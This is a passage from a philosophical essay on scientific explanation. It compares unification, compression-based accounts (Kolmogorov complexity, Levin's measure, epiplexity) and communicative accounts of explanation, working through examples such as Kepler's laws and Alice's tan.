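Friedman admitted that he had little to say about what makes a statement independently acceptable. Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?*, suggest that evidence is enough to accept a statement when it makes the statement sufficiently probable. They also show that, under Friedman's definition, only a single law can reduce the number of independently acceptable statements. This is a problem because deriving Kepler's laws takes both Newton's laws of motion and his law of gravitation. If physicists could establish the laws of motion with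 colliding balls, and the law of gravitation by measuring the pull between lead spheres, then Newton's mechanics would count as two laws and so could not explain the orbits. Kitcher criticised the definition in 1976, and many philosophers think his criticism is fatal, but Roche and Sober think a modified version of the definition survives it.

Derivations can also need extra premises. To derive the Boyle–Charles law from mechanics, for instance, physicists need a statement that connects temperature with the motion of molecules. Roche and Sober point out that if each of two derivations needs its own linking statement, replacing two laws with one theory raises the number of statements from two to three.

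They also doubt that explaining several facts together always means unifying them. If a rose and a fire hydrant are both red, the right explanation is that each is red for its own reasons. They accept that unifying theories are often more likely to be true or to predict well, but they think this is a reason to believe such theories and doesn't settle which facts explain which.

### Counting patterns of argument

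Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, kept the idea of unification but changed what to count. The fuller version, *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (Kitcher 1989), defines an *argument pattern* as an argument with blanks, together with instructions for filling them and a record of which lines are premises and which follow from others.

One of his examples comes from Mendel's work on heredity. A gene has two versions, A and a. Plants with at least one A have one trait, and plants with two copies of a have another. Each parent passes on one of its two copies, with equal probability. If both parents have one copy of each version, a quarter of their offspring should be AA, half Aa and a quarter aa, which gives three plants with the first trait for every one with the second. The traits are blanks to be filled in, so the same argument works for tall and short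 peas and for round and wrinkled ones.

Later geneticists found exceptions to Mendel's laws and replaced more of the argument with blanks. In the version Kitcher associates with T. H. Morgan, the chance that a parent passes on two particular genes is no longer fixed, because genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together. By the time of molecular genetics, even the one half had become a blank. Counting laws would miss most of what unified genetics by then. Kitcher observes that few general laws about the transmission of genes were left, but geneticists were still deriving results about many species in much the same way.

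Kitcher holds that the explanations available to a scientific community are the arguments that best unify what it believes. Arguments unify better when they yield more conclusions, use fewer patterns, and use more *stringent* patterns, which are those that set more demanding conditions for an argument to fit them. If stringency didn't count, "P, therefore P" would unify best, since that one pattern yields every accepted statement.

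This approach offers a way to exclude Douglas's barometer. Kitcher applied it to a similar case, calculating a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow. The height can also be derived from how people made the flagpole, and that kind of argument works at night and for things that cast no shadow, so keeping the shadow pattern as well adds a pattern without adding conclusions. Similarly, meteorologists can derive both the rain and the falling barometer from the state of the air, even where there is no barometer. Kitcher did not need to say first what causes what, because he held that people's beliefs about causes come from the arguments that best unify their other beliefs.

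But Kitcher gave no rule for weighing the number of conclusions, the number of patterns and their stringency against one another. Suppose one set of arguments yields 100 conclusions from two patterns and another yields 120 from three equally stringent ones. His account doesn't determine which is better. He accepted that some cases might have no answer, and argued that the comparisons scientists face are clear enough without such a rule.

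### Counting bits

Measuring everything in bits avoids some of these problems. For example, joining two laws with "and" saves nothing, because the result is as long as the two laws together. Gregory Chaitin, one of the mathematicians who developed the theory of shortest programs, even claimed in a 2006 essay that "comprehension is compression" (quoted in Queloz and Beckmann 2026, *Why We Care About Understanding*).

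The standard measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program *p* that makes a fixed general-purpose computer *U* print a string *x* and stop:

$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}.$$

The choice of programming language matters, but only up to a constant, because a program can include a translator from one language to another. No general method finds the shortest program for every string, so in practice people compare particular descriptions. A common way to do this is to divide the description into a model *M* and the data *D* restated with its help. The model compresses the data if

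$$L(M) + L(D \mid M) < L(D),$$

where *L* is length in bits. The second term covers whatever the model fails to predict.

Tycho's best angle measurements were accurate to about 2 arcminutes. A circle contains 10,800 intervals of that size, so each angle takes about 13.4 bits to record. Suppose that Kepler's laws and the numbers for the orbits take 2,000 bits to state, and that recording the difference between each measured angle and the calculated one takes 2 bits. A thousand angles then take 4,000 bits with the laws, compared with 13,400 as a list, but a hundred angles take 2,200 bits with the laws, compared with 1,340 as a list. The laws make the description shorter once there are at least 176 angles.

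This calculation has the same form as the break-even inequality, but the fixed term is the length of the laws rather than the effort of finding them, and the saving is in storage rather than computing steps. The 176 are also observations already made, whereas the saved-work view counts questions people will ask later.

On this measure, Kepler's laws explain Tycho's planetary positions. Newton's laws do little better on those positions alone, because Kepler's already fit them about as closely as Tycho could measure. Newton's laws do much better when the data also include tides and falling stones. Whether Newton explained more than Kepler therefore depends on how much one is trying to describe. Friedman would have welcomed this result, since he thought scientific understanding concerned the whole body of accepted facts.

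### Wilkenfeld's logic teacher

A book can contain a short description that its owner doesn't understand, so Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, applies the idea to people. Just after cramming for an exam, his logic students might be able to recite more facts about logic than he can, but most of them don't yet understand it as he does. For instance, they may have memorised a derivation of De Morgan's laws that takes 20 or 30 steps (one of these laws is that "not both A and B" is equivalent to "not A, or not B"). Wilkenfeld hasn't memorised the derivation, but he can work it out again from the more basic facts, rules and rough strategies he remembers.

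In his terms, a person has a *representation* and a *process* for getting more information out of it. He proposes that, in a given context, one person understands something better than another to the extent that their process can generate more information of a useful kind from an accurate representation with a shorter description. The context determines what is useful. For example, knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses won't help anyone in a logic exam.

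Wilkenfeld also describes a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire soundness proof, which shows that a system of logic never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Forgetting even one fairly trivial step would have left the student lost, whereas an experienced logician could have reconstructed it. Wilkenfeld argues that understanding also requires applying knowledge to new cases, so the logician's advantage is not simply having more useful knowledge. It also matters how much a person can generate from how little.

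The definition compares how well people understand, which helps with simple explanations. When Wilkenfeld tells his six-year-old daughter that he is late because a meeting ran long, she seems to understand, although nothing in that sentence is compressed. He grants that she has some understanding, but his wife, who has been stuck in meetings herself, understands his lateness better because she can work out more about what probably happened.

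Causes have no special place in this account. Wilkenfeld couldn't remember who had killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, but he knew that the assassination set off the First World War, and he inferred from this that the killers were foreign and the victim was important. He takes this as a case of understanding an event partly through its effects.

Compression also protects against mistaking random errors for part of a pattern. Wilkenfeld gives the example of 22 data points that roughly follow a quadratic curve. A polynomial of degree ten can fit them more closely, but it will predict new points badly because it also fits some of the error. Yet his definition implies that the polynomial gives more understanding to someone who wants to understand only those 22 points, because remembering it takes less space than remembering the quadratic and the exact error at each point. Wilkenfeld accepts this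 uncomfortable consequence. He holds that the quadratic is better for understanding how the points fit into the wider world, so even on his account, the better description depends on whether there will be further questions.

Understanding also depends on the process a person uses to derive information from what they have stored. Wilkenfeld admits that a rule about repeated symbols could shorten a proof without helping anyone understand it. He answers that computers can store proofs that way, but people could hardly ever do so. Similarly, someone who only knows which button starts a computer program doesn't understand much of what it calculates. In both cases he appeals to what people can do with their own minds, so his account depends on their limits. Speed is not part of his definition, however. If two teachers reach the same derivations from the same few facts, they understand logic equally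 well, even if one takes a minute and the other a week.

### Kepler and the stenographer

Queloz and Beckmann think Chaitin confuses understanding with one of its effects. They imagine a stenographer who rewrites Tycho's catalogue in shorthand. The new book is much shorter and preserves every entry, but astronomers learn nothing new about the planets from it. They did learn a great deal from Kepler's work, which also shortened the catalogue.

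On their account, understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts are related that is good enough to make predictions. Compression follows from having this model, because people don't need to store separately what they can already predict. They call compression the model's "shadow". The stenographer also needs a model, since abbreviating well requires some idea of which words and symbols recur. That model describes Tycho's notation and would work on other books that use it, whereas Kepler's would predict where the planets will be next year.

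A supporter of Chaitin could reply that shorthand is poor compression. Once the stenographer has removed all waste from the notation, each angle still takes 13.4 bits, and the only way to shorten the catalogue further is to find regularities in how the planets move. This is a good reply for a long catalogue, but with the illustrative figures above, the shortest description of 100 angles leaves out Kepler's laws. The laws are just as true of those 100 positions as of a longer catalogue, and they would predict the next one equally well. We therefore can't use length alone to identify what Kepler understood and the stenographer didn't.

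For this reason, Queloz and Beckmann say that what people ultimately want is a model that makes *future* data short to describe while being reasonably short itself:

$$\min_M \; L(D_{\text{future}} \mid M) + \lambda L(M).$$

The number λ sets how much a short model matters compared with accurate prediction. On this account, λ is high for people partly because they have to teach one another and decide whom to trust. Future data isn't available, so people fit their models to past data and hope the regularities continue.

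An example from logic tests both accounts. Logicians usually write with several connectives, such as "and", "or" and "not", but one is enough. The *Sheffer stroke*, A ↑ B, means "not both A and B", so A ↑ A means "not A". In 1917 Jean Nicod reduced the whole of propositional logic to a single axiom that uses only this stroke. Paul Humphreys argued in 1993 that such systems are more unified than ordinary ones but harder to understand. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the saving is a false economy, because everything one then writes in the system gets longer. "A or B", which normally takes three symbols, becomes

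$$(A \uparrow A) \uparrow (B \uparrow B),$$

which takes eleven. They add that the reduction is still a real discovery for someone who studies logic itself.

Length is only part of the problem, though. A logician could define "or" once as an abbreviation, using a few symbols, and every later formula would be as short as before. But proofs from Nicod's axiom would still take far more steps than proofs in an ordinary system. Description length does not count those steps, even though they make more work for anyone writing the proofs.

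### Short descriptions that leave the work undone

The short description in this example is merely tedious to use, but others are impossible to use in practice, such as "the setting that opens the lock" for the lock with 100 switches. Someone standing at the door would find the full list of switch positions much more useful.

The two views also differ on knowledge that saves work without shortening a description. Carroll's lemma, that 12345679 × 9 = 111111111, follows from the ordinary rules of multiplication. Those rules already describe every product, so adding the lemma only makes the description longer, but it also makes some products much easier to work out.

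A scientific description can be short and still leave something important unexplained. Suppose three stars of similar mass attract one another. Newton's laws determine how they will move, given 21 numbers: each star's mass, three coordinates for its position and three for its velocity. For two stars, 14 numbers are enough. Both descriptions compress paths that may go on for millions of years. But two stars that are bound together trace the same ellipses over and over, whereas three typically move chaotically, so a tiny difference in where they start eventually leads to completely different paths. Neither description explains why adding a third star makes this difference.

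An answer would mention that several quantities never change in a two-star system, including the energy, the angular momentum and the direction in which the ellipse points. These constants keep the stars on fixed curves, and a small error in the starting position only moves them to slightly different curves. Three stars have too few such constants to confine them, and each close encounter magnifies small differences. All of this follows from Newton's laws, so adding it to the description of the stars' paths makes it longer but no more accurate.

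The length of the description gives some indication of how chaotic the three stars are, but it doesn't explain why they are chaotic. If small errors grow tenfold every thousand years, reproducing the paths for another thousand years with the same accuracy requires stating the starting values to one more digit. The description of the three stars therefore keeps growing, while that of the two stars hardly grows.

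A supporter of the compression view could say the data should be a long list of systems, each marked as chaotic or regular. A general fact about conserved quantities would seem to shorten the list. But a short program could simulate each system from slightly different starting points and mark it according to what happened. If computation is unlimited, this program can replace the general fact. The fact is useful because computation is limited, and an astronomer who knows it can often tell which systems to be wary of without simulating them.

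### Charging for running time

Leonid Levin, a computer scientist, proposed a measure that includes running time. It adds the logarithm of the number of steps *t*(*p*) that a program takes to the program's length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\,|p| + \log_2 t(p)\,\},$$

where *p* ranges over the programs that print *x*. Doubling the running time therefore costs the same as adding one bit. There is a reason for this exchange rate. Someone who has to find a program by trying all the possibilities has twice as many to try for each extra bit of length, and needs twice as long to test them if each runs for twice as long.

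The table applies the measure to the lock and to the earlier programs of 1,000 and 1,003 bits. The figures are calculated assuming that the instruction to try every setting takes 60 bits, that each try counts as one step, and that the computer runs a billion steps a second.

| Description | Length in bits | Running time in steps | Length plus log of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock: try every setting | 60 | up to 2^100 | 160 |
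| Lock: the setting written out | 100 | about 100 | 107 |
| Program that runs for a century | 1,000 | about 3.2 × 10^18 | 1,061 |
| Program that runs for a second | 1,003 | 10^9 | 1,033 |

The instruction to search and the century-long program are better if only length counts. If running time counts too, the written-out setting and the quick program are better, as they would be for anyone who had to use them. In Levin's measure, a longer running time makes a program worse, while in Bennett's logical depth it is a sign that the result is worth having. The two are compatible, since a result that takes a long time to compute is valuable to someone who can receive it without computing it.

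Levin's measure still gives very little weight to time. With Machin's formula and long division, computing a million digits of pi takes about a trillion steps, for which the measure adds only 40 bits to the program's length. The printed table takes 3.3 million bits, so the formula is far shorter by this measure. That would be true even for someone who needed digits every day and had no computer, because the measure counts a single run, however often anyone needs the answer.

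In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) limit running time instead of adding a penalty for it. They consider only models that an observer has enough computing power to use, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. *Epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity", is the information in that model. *Time-bounded entropy* is the information that remains unpredictable to the observer.

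Pseudorandom generators show why a limit on computing power matters. These programs stretch a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of bits. Cryptographers believe that some of them produce strings that no polynomial-time method can distinguish from coin tosses without the seed. The generator and the seed together give a very short description of such a string. But for an observer with limited computing power and no seed, the string is almost all entropy and contains next to nothing to learn.

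Conway's Game of Life is the opposite case, because a limited observer can find more to learn in it than its rules contain. It is played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules determine everything that follows. They produce *gliders*, groups of five live cells that move one cell diagonally every four steps. To find out where a glider will be after 4,000 steps, one can apply the rules to the 25 cells in and around it at each step, which takes 100,000 updates. If nothing is in its way, one can instead add 1,000 to, or subtract 1,000 from, each of its row and column numbers.

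An observer with unlimited computing power could just run the rules. Finzi and colleagues argue that a limited observer would do better to learn what kinds of objects there are and how they behave, and could end up with a model that contains more than the program that generated the data. They make a similar point about AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level using only the rules and games against itself. The rules and learning method are easy to describe, but the resulting model is large.

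This reverses part of the compression view, since an agent with little computing power may need a longer description than one with plenty. It also explains why the fact about conserved quantities can be worth remembering, even for someone who already knows the laws it follows from. Someone who had to sort thousands of star systems into chaotic and regular ones, without time to simulate them, would have good reason to remember it.

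Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks on the data. Their simplest method adds up, over the course of training, the amount by which the prediction error exceeds its final level. They report that the estimates track how well models do on later tasks, but warn that a high estimate doesn't guarantee success on any particular task. Like Levin's measure, epiplexity doesn't depend on which questions people will ask. The Game of Life has the same epiplexity for two observers with the same computing power, even if only one of them will ever ask about gliders.

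## Explanation as a short message to a particular listener

On the message view, a listener needs an explanation when they lack something that a speaker can supply briefly. How good the explanation is depends on what the listener already knows, what they want to find out, and how much effort the message takes to produce and understand. An explanation can be worth giving even if the listener never asks a related question afterwards. For example, a driver who asks why the road is closed may need only the words "there was an accident".

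### What a why-question asks for

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to start with what people are asking when they ask why. He identified a why-question with three things: its *topic*, the fact the questioner asks about; its *contrast class*, a set of alternatives that includes the topic; and its *relevance relation*, which determines what sort of reason the questioner wants. People usually state only the topic and leave the listener to work out the rest.

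One of his examples concerns paresis, a brain disease that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. Suppose someone asks why the mayor has paresis when his brothers don't. We can answer that he had untreated syphilis. But if every member of the mayor's country club has had untreated syphilis, and someone asks why he has paresis when the other members don't, that answer doesn't explain the difference, and there may be no other answer.

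The relevance relation can also change the right answer. If a father asks why the porch light is on, and his son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb, the son is probably being rude. The father wanted to hear that they were expecting company. But if the two are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, the same reply is the right one.

Some why-questions need no answer. According to van Fraassen, a why-question arises only if accepted background knowledge implies that what it asks about is true and the alternatives are false, and leaves open that there is a relevant reason. Kepler's question of why there are exactly six planets arose in his day but doesn't arise now. Newton declined to answer it long before anyone found a seventh planet, and van Fraassen took this as evidence that a good theory need not explain every fact in its domain.

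He also thought that a change of context could reverse the direction of an explanation. In a story he wrote to show this, a guest asks why a tower casts such a long shadow over the terrace, and the owner answers by giving the tower's height. A maid later tells the guest that the owner chose that height so that the shadow would cover the terrace, where he had first declared his love to a woman he then killed. Here the shadow seems to explain the tower. But the story doesn't clearly show that an effect can explain its cause, because the owner's wish for a shadow led him to build the tower so high, and he had that wish before the shadow existed.

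### What the listener already knew

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed in 1980 that people want explanations of facts that surprise them. On his account, an explanation is information that would have made the fact less surprising to the listener, given what they knew before learning the fact. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) adapts one of his examples, in which Alice comes back from a work trip with a tan. Her friend Bob asks why she is so tanned, and she says, "I was just in Rome!"

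Suppose Bob would have given Alice a 10 percent chance of being tanned if he knew nothing about her trip, and a 60 percent chance if he knew she had been in Rome. Her answer then explains the tan to him. If he had heard that it rained in Rome all week, learning about the trip would have left his estimate near 10 percent, and he would still be puzzled.

Van Fraassen judged an answer by how well it singles out the topic from the rest of the contrast class, and this standard can give a different result from Gärdenfors's. In one of van Fraassen's examples there are 1,000 alternatives. Before the answer, the topic and nine others each have a probability of 9.9 percent. After it, the topic has a probability of 9 percent and every other alternative about 0.09 percent. The answer makes the topic slightly less probable, so on Gärdenfors's account it explains nothing. But the topic is now about 100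 times as probable as any other alternative, and van Fraassen counted this in the answer's favour.

He also considered whether the answer is likely to be true, and whether a better answer makes it irrelevant. Suppose a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, but only because women more often apply to departments that reject most applicants. If the university rejected Janet, her having applied to history is a better explanation than her being a woman, because once we know her department, her sex makes no difference to her chances. Van Fraassen had no formula for combining these considerations and doubted that one would be very useful.

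### Information that explains nothing

A common objection to accounts like these is that much informative talk explains nothing. Wesley Salmon gave the example of a man who takes birth control pills. If a listener knows that the pills prevent pregnancy but doesn't know whether men can become pregnant, learning that the man takes them makes it less surprising that he isn't pregnant. This meets Gärdenfors's condition, even though the pills aren't the reason he isn't pregnant.

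Van Fraassen could say that the pills are not relevant in the way the questioner wants. But Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that he had put no limits on the relevance relation, so anything could explain anything if a suitable relation was chosen. He had deliberately let even witches' spells count as relevant, since people can later reject such answers by judging them against accepted science. That test excludes the spells but not Douglas's barometer, because it is accepted science that rain is more likely when a barometer falls. Only a restriction on relevance can exclude the barometer.

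Harding and colleagues add this restriction by assuming that "because" introduces a cause. The pills did not cause the man's failure to become pregnant, and the barometer does not cause the rain, so neither is an explanation, however informative it may be.

Harding and colleagues think their account can also accommodate the examples that led van Fraassen to let relevance vary. In one of these, from N. R. Hanson, a physician attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to faulty brakes, and a town planner to tall shrubs at the bend. Harding and colleagues reply that all four are describing parts of the same causal history, and that each chooses the part their audience can use. A physician who saw the crash and is testifying about whether the driver was distracted, for example, shouldn't talk about internal injuries.

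This is a good reply to the objection, but it means that the message view relies on a separate account of causes, to which it adds an account of which causes to mention to whom. The view doesn't cover Dowek's row of fours, since nothing causes 12345679 × 36 to equal 444444444. Harding and colleagues suggest that their formal methods could be extended to mathematical explanation, but leave this to future work.

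In *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, Cope and McBurney (2021) describe explaining as a cooperative game in which the players try to increase the listener's understanding as much as possible, and they count any sequence of observations that increases it as an explanation. Their measure of understanding combines how compactly the listener stores the relevant information, how well it connects with the rest of what they know, how well they can use it, and whether they say they understand. By this standard, a field guide that taught someone to recognise a bird could be an explanation of the bird. The measure relies on quantities that no computer can calculate, and Cope and McBurney leave the case of listeners with limited time and memory to later work.

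### The trip to Rome, with numbers

Harding and colleagues describe what Bob knows with *structural causal models*. Such a model has *exogenous* variables, whose values come from outside it, and *endogenous* variables, whose values it determines. For each endogenous variable, a function gives its value from the other variables. The model also has a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. To *intervene* on a variable is to replace its function with a fixed value and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

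In the holiday example, let A mean that Alice was in Rome, B that it was sunny there, and C that something else gave her a tan, such as a tanning salon. She is tanned (E) if she was in Rome and it was sunny, or if the other cause was at work:

$$E = (A \wedge B) \vee C.$$

Alice ends up tanned in five of the eight combinations of A, B and C. Bob can see that she is tanned, so he knows that one of these five is true.

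| Alice in Rome | Sunny in Rome | Other cause | "I'm tanned because I was in Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | No | True |
| Yes | No | Yes | False |
| No | Yes | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | True |

The simplest test of whether one thing caused another is whether the second would have happened without the first. In the last row, Alice's trip to Rome fails this test, because she also went to the salon and would have been tanned anyway. But Harding and colleagues want both the trip and the salon to count as causes, so they use accounts of causation that treat the trip as a cause if it would have made the difference had she not gone to the salon.

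They then describe a *literal listener*, who rules out every situation in which the message is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged:

$$P_{L0}(w \mid m) \propto \text{Prior}(w) \cdot \mathbf{1}[m \text{ is true in } w].$$

Here *w* is a possible situation, *m* is the message, and the last term is 1 if the message is true in that situation and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose for simplicity that Bob starts out thinking the five situations are equally likely. The probability that it was sunny in Rome is then 3/5. "Because I was in Rome" leaves two situations, and it was sunny in both, so the probability rises to 1 even though Alice didn't mention the weather. The probability of another cause falls from 4/5 to 1/2.

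Part of this comes from the word "because". If Alice had only said she had been in Rome, without offering it as a reason, three situations would remain and the probability of sun would be 2/3. If Bob already knew that it had rained there all week, only the first and third rows would be possible. Her answer is false in both, so he would have good reason to keep asking.

### Choosing what to say

The speaker in the model knows which situation is the true one and wants to help the listener. The listener has to choose among some actions, and the reward *R* for each depends on the situation. The speaker predicts how the literal listener would act after each message and works out the reward he would get:

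$$U_S(m, w) = \sum_a \pi_{L0}(a \mid m)\, R(a, w),$$

where π is the probability that he takes action *a* after hearing *m*. Messages also take effort to produce and to process, so the speaker subtracts a cost:

$$P_S(m \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta_S\,[\,U_S(m, w) - \text{Cost}(m)\,]\big).$$

The number β measures how reliably she picks the best message. As it grows, she almost always does.

One of their examples shows how message length matters. Bob comes home to find some of his milk gone. He knows that Charlie, Dana or both took it, and he asks Alice, who knows that both did. Bob wants to confront whoever was responsible. He scores 1 for confronting exactly the right people, −1 for confronting only the innocent flatmate, and 0 for getting it half right.

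Suppose the three possibilities start out equally likely. If Alice says that Charlie took the milk, Bob still doesn't know whether Charlie acted alone or both flatmates took it. Confronting Charlie and confronting both then look equally good to him, and choosing between them at random scores 1/2 on average. If she names both flatmates, he confronts both and scores 1. The longer answer therefore earns half a point more, before subtracting points for Alice's effort. If naming both subtracts 0.2 points more than naming one, Alice names both. If it subtracts 0.7 more, the extra effort outweighs the gain, so she names only one and Bob gets a less complete explanation.

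What Bob expects also affects how much Alice has to say. Suppose he knows that Dana takes his milk on nine days out of ten and Charlie on one day out of ten, independently. When he hears that Charlie took it, he will think it nine times as likely that both took it as that Charlie acted alone. He confronts both and scores 1. The shorter answer therefore does as well as the longer one, and Alice will prefer it if it takes even slightly less effort.

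Longer messages aren't always harder to interpret. "The short circuit caused the fire" and "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire" may refer to the same event, but most listeners would find the second harder to interpret. Someone who had heard people discussing the year's most noteworthy event, but didn't know the term "short circuit", might find the second easier. Similarly, if Bob would struggle to work out that Rome had been sunny, it could be better for Alice to tell him.

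The model also includes a *pragmatic listener*, who considers why the speaker chose this message and not another:

$$P_L(w \mid m) \propto \text{Prior}(w) \cdot P_S(m \mid w).$$

This explains how citing a cause the listener already knows can help. Suppose Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot last week, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows his lateness is one reason, and he asks Alice why Charlie is cross with him. She has time to mention only one thing, and says, "because you were late". If the birthday had mattered too, she would have mentioned it instead, so Bob can infer that it didn't and apologise only for being late.

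Harding and colleagues define the value of an explanation as the listener's reward after hearing it minus the reward he would have got without it. A true explanation can therefore have negative value. In another of their examples, a house with a thatched roof has burned down in a drought, and Bob is wondering whether to replace his own thatched roof. He doesn't know whether such fires are caused by thatch alone, drought alone, either one, or only both together. In fact, it takes both. Citing the thatch is as informative as citing the drought, since each rules out one of the four possibilities, but the thatch is what matters for his decision.

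Under their payoffs, a literal listener with β set to 1, who often fails to pick the best option, has a 73 percent chance of replacing the roof if he hears about the thatch, 58 percent if he hears about the drought, and 62 percent if he hears nothing. The explanation about the drought therefore leaves him slightly worse off than no explanation. A listener who always chose the best option given his beliefs would replace the roof in all three cases.

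### Explanatory virtues and judgments about causes

Harding and colleagues use the model to derive five features that philosophers often look for in a good explanation. It should suit the listener's interests, fit what they already know, cite relationships that hold in a range of conditions, be short and easy to follow, and give the right level of detail. Earlier formal accounts made some of these features rules, but in this model they follow from trying to be useful with little effort. A listener with unusual beliefs or aims may be better off with an explanation that lacks some of them.

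In their example of the right level of detail, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red is pecking at a scarlet target. "Because it's scarlet" is a true explanation, but "because it's red" is a better one. A listener buying more targets for the pigeon would conclude from the first answer that they had to be scarlet, since otherwise the speaker would have said "red".

Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener wants to do. For these cases, Harding and colleagues suppose that the listener is playing a *manipulation game*. The listener picks one variable, and his score depends on how often changing it would change the outcome, across the circumstances that might arise.

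Suppose that 10 percent of houses are thatched and 60 percent of years have a drought. If a fire requires both thatch and drought, changing the roof makes a difference in the 60 percent of years with a drought, while changing the weather makes a difference only to the 10 percent of houses that are thatched. The speaker should therefore cite the thatch, which is the rarer cause. If either is enough for a fire, changing the roof makes a difference only in the 40 percent of years without a drought, while changing the weather makes a difference to the 90 percent of houses that aren't thatched. In that case she should cite the drought.

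Psychologists have found this pattern in several experiments. People tend to cite the abnormal cause when an outcome needs two causes, and the normal one when either is enough. In a 2022 study by Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, listeners could also infer from the cause a speaker cited whether the outcome had needed both causes, or which cause was normal. The pragmatic listener in the model makes the same inferences.

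These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence for the message view than they may seem. Harding and colleagues show that the model reproduces the direction of each effect, which earlier experiments had already found, but they don't test how closely it matches the effects' sizes. The effects could also arise without communication, if people judge how strong a cause is by imagining how things might have gone otherwise. Harding and colleagues regard this as compatible with their account, since a speaker might imagine those alternatives on a listener's behalf. But because the two accounts are compatible, we can't tell from the data whether people cite these causes to help a listener.

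### Directions to a hidden treasure

*Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on a similar idea, using explanations of how to do something instead of why something happened. Participants saw maps of a dungeon containing treasure and wrote messages to help a partner who could see only their immediate surroundings.

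The researchers first scored each message by simulation. A large language model, DeepSeek-R1, turned the message into a rough program for moving around the map, and a simulated player followed it. The score was

$$U = -\alpha \cdot \text{replans} - \beta \cdot \text{path length} + \gamma \cdot \text{success rate},$$

where a replan means that the player got stuck and had to have the message interpreted again. The researchers then chose a good, a medium and a bad message for each map according to these scores and tested them on people.

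| Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write messages for 24 maps | 50 | 1,200 messages, averaging 21 words |
| Rate how helpful the selected messages are | 50 | Ratings rose by about 18 points from bad to medium and again from medium to good |
| Find the treasure without a message | 50 | Baseline for comparison |
| Find the treasure with a message | 150 | Paths averaged 7.7 steps shorter than the baseline, and 3.7 steps shorter for each increase in quality |

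The simulation's scores predicted how helpful people found a message, but the message's length did not. Messages failed in the simulation when they left out too much or when they gave long lists of turns, where one mistake could make all the later turns wrong. Messages that told people what moves to make led to shorter paths, but on harder maps people rated messages more highly if they also described where the treasure was or mentioned landmarks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this information helps listeners find their way again after a mistake.

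The writers also wrote considerably longer messages for maps with many corridors and dead ends, where a wrong turn takes longer to undo, but not for maps with more distant treasures. We would expect this if speakers add words where their listener would otherwise lose the most.

The experiments are good evidence that people value explanations by what they enable a listener to do. They give less support to the idea that speakers give up some of that value to save effort. Zhou and colleagues describe explainers as weighing the listener's success against the effort of communicating, but the formula for *U* has no term for the length of the message or the effort of writing it. The burdens it does include fall on the listener who follows the directions. Researchers could test whether speakers make this trade by charging them for each word and seeing what they leave out.

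### Showing that one understands, and teaching it

Queloz and Beckmann think the need to communicate affects how people understand things as well as what they say about them. Finite memory explains why people's mental models can't be overwhelmingly complex, but not why people want their understanding to consist of a few general principles. Queloz and Beckmann attribute that preference to two social needs.

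One use of explanation is to help people decide whom to trust. A patient can't watch a doctor work for years before deciding whether to follow her advice, and a long record of success may come from routine cases and be a poor guide to how she will handle a difficult one. But he can ask her to explain the diagnosis, or what she would do if the treatment failed, and someone who has only memorised the usual answers will probably struggle. A doctor who can state a few clear principles passes this test more easily than one who relies on many small impressions, even if both are equally good at treating patients.

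Explanation also lets people learn from those who understand. A teacher has to convey much more than a doctor explaining a diagnosis, because the student should end up able to do what the teacher can do. Queloz and Beckmann see explaining as an attempt to pass on a mental model, which succeeds if the listener forms the model and finds the facts less surprising as a result. A model is easier to pass on as a few principles in a memorable order. Where a system has to predict well but doesn't have to explain itself or teach, Queloz and Beckmann expect accurate models that people can't follow, such as large climate models and neural networks.

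Queloz and Beckmann's argument is plausible, but it is a hypothesis about why people value understanding, and they don't test it. It is hard to tell how much of the preference for simple principles is social. They acknowledge that simple models are easier to remember and less likely to fit random errors in the data, so even someone who lived alone would have reasons to prefer them. Kepler's case fits the need to teach better than the need for trust, since most astronomers learned his laws without following his argument for them and could check his tables against the sky.

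### When the listener is a scientific community

The listener, Bob, is one person with one question. Harding and colleagues suggest treating a scientific community as the listener instead, which would take several changes to the model, but they leave this to future work.

The first is to represent what the community knows, which is difficult because its members know different things. Suppose an author is deciding whether to add a page of background to a paper with 1,000 readers. Each reader will spend a minute on the page, and each one who lacks the background will save half an hour of looking it up. If 50 readers lack it, the page takes 1,000 minutes to read in total and saves 1,500, so adding it is best for the community even though most readers don't need it. If only 20 lack it, the page saves just 600 minutes, so leaving it out is best even though those 20 need it.

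It is also hard to say what a community wants to do with an explanation. The manipulation game is meant for listeners whose plans are unknown, but it rewards only the ability to change the outcome. Astronomers can't move Mars, and they mostly wanted Kepler's laws for prediction. Harding and colleagues say the game could be extended to questions about what would happen if things were different. Someone applying it to science would still have to decide which of these questions to include and how to weight them, even those nobody has thought of yet.

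The model also assumes that the listener already knows which variables exist and is unsure only about their values and relationships. Bob, for example, has heard of Rome, sunshine and tanning salons. But scientific explanations often introduce something new, as Mendel's did when he explained the traits of peas by hereditary factors that nobody had seen. A listener without the concept of a gene isn't considering any situations that contain one, so the message has nothing to rule out. Harding and colleagues suggest that a more complex representation of the listener's knowledge might deal with this.

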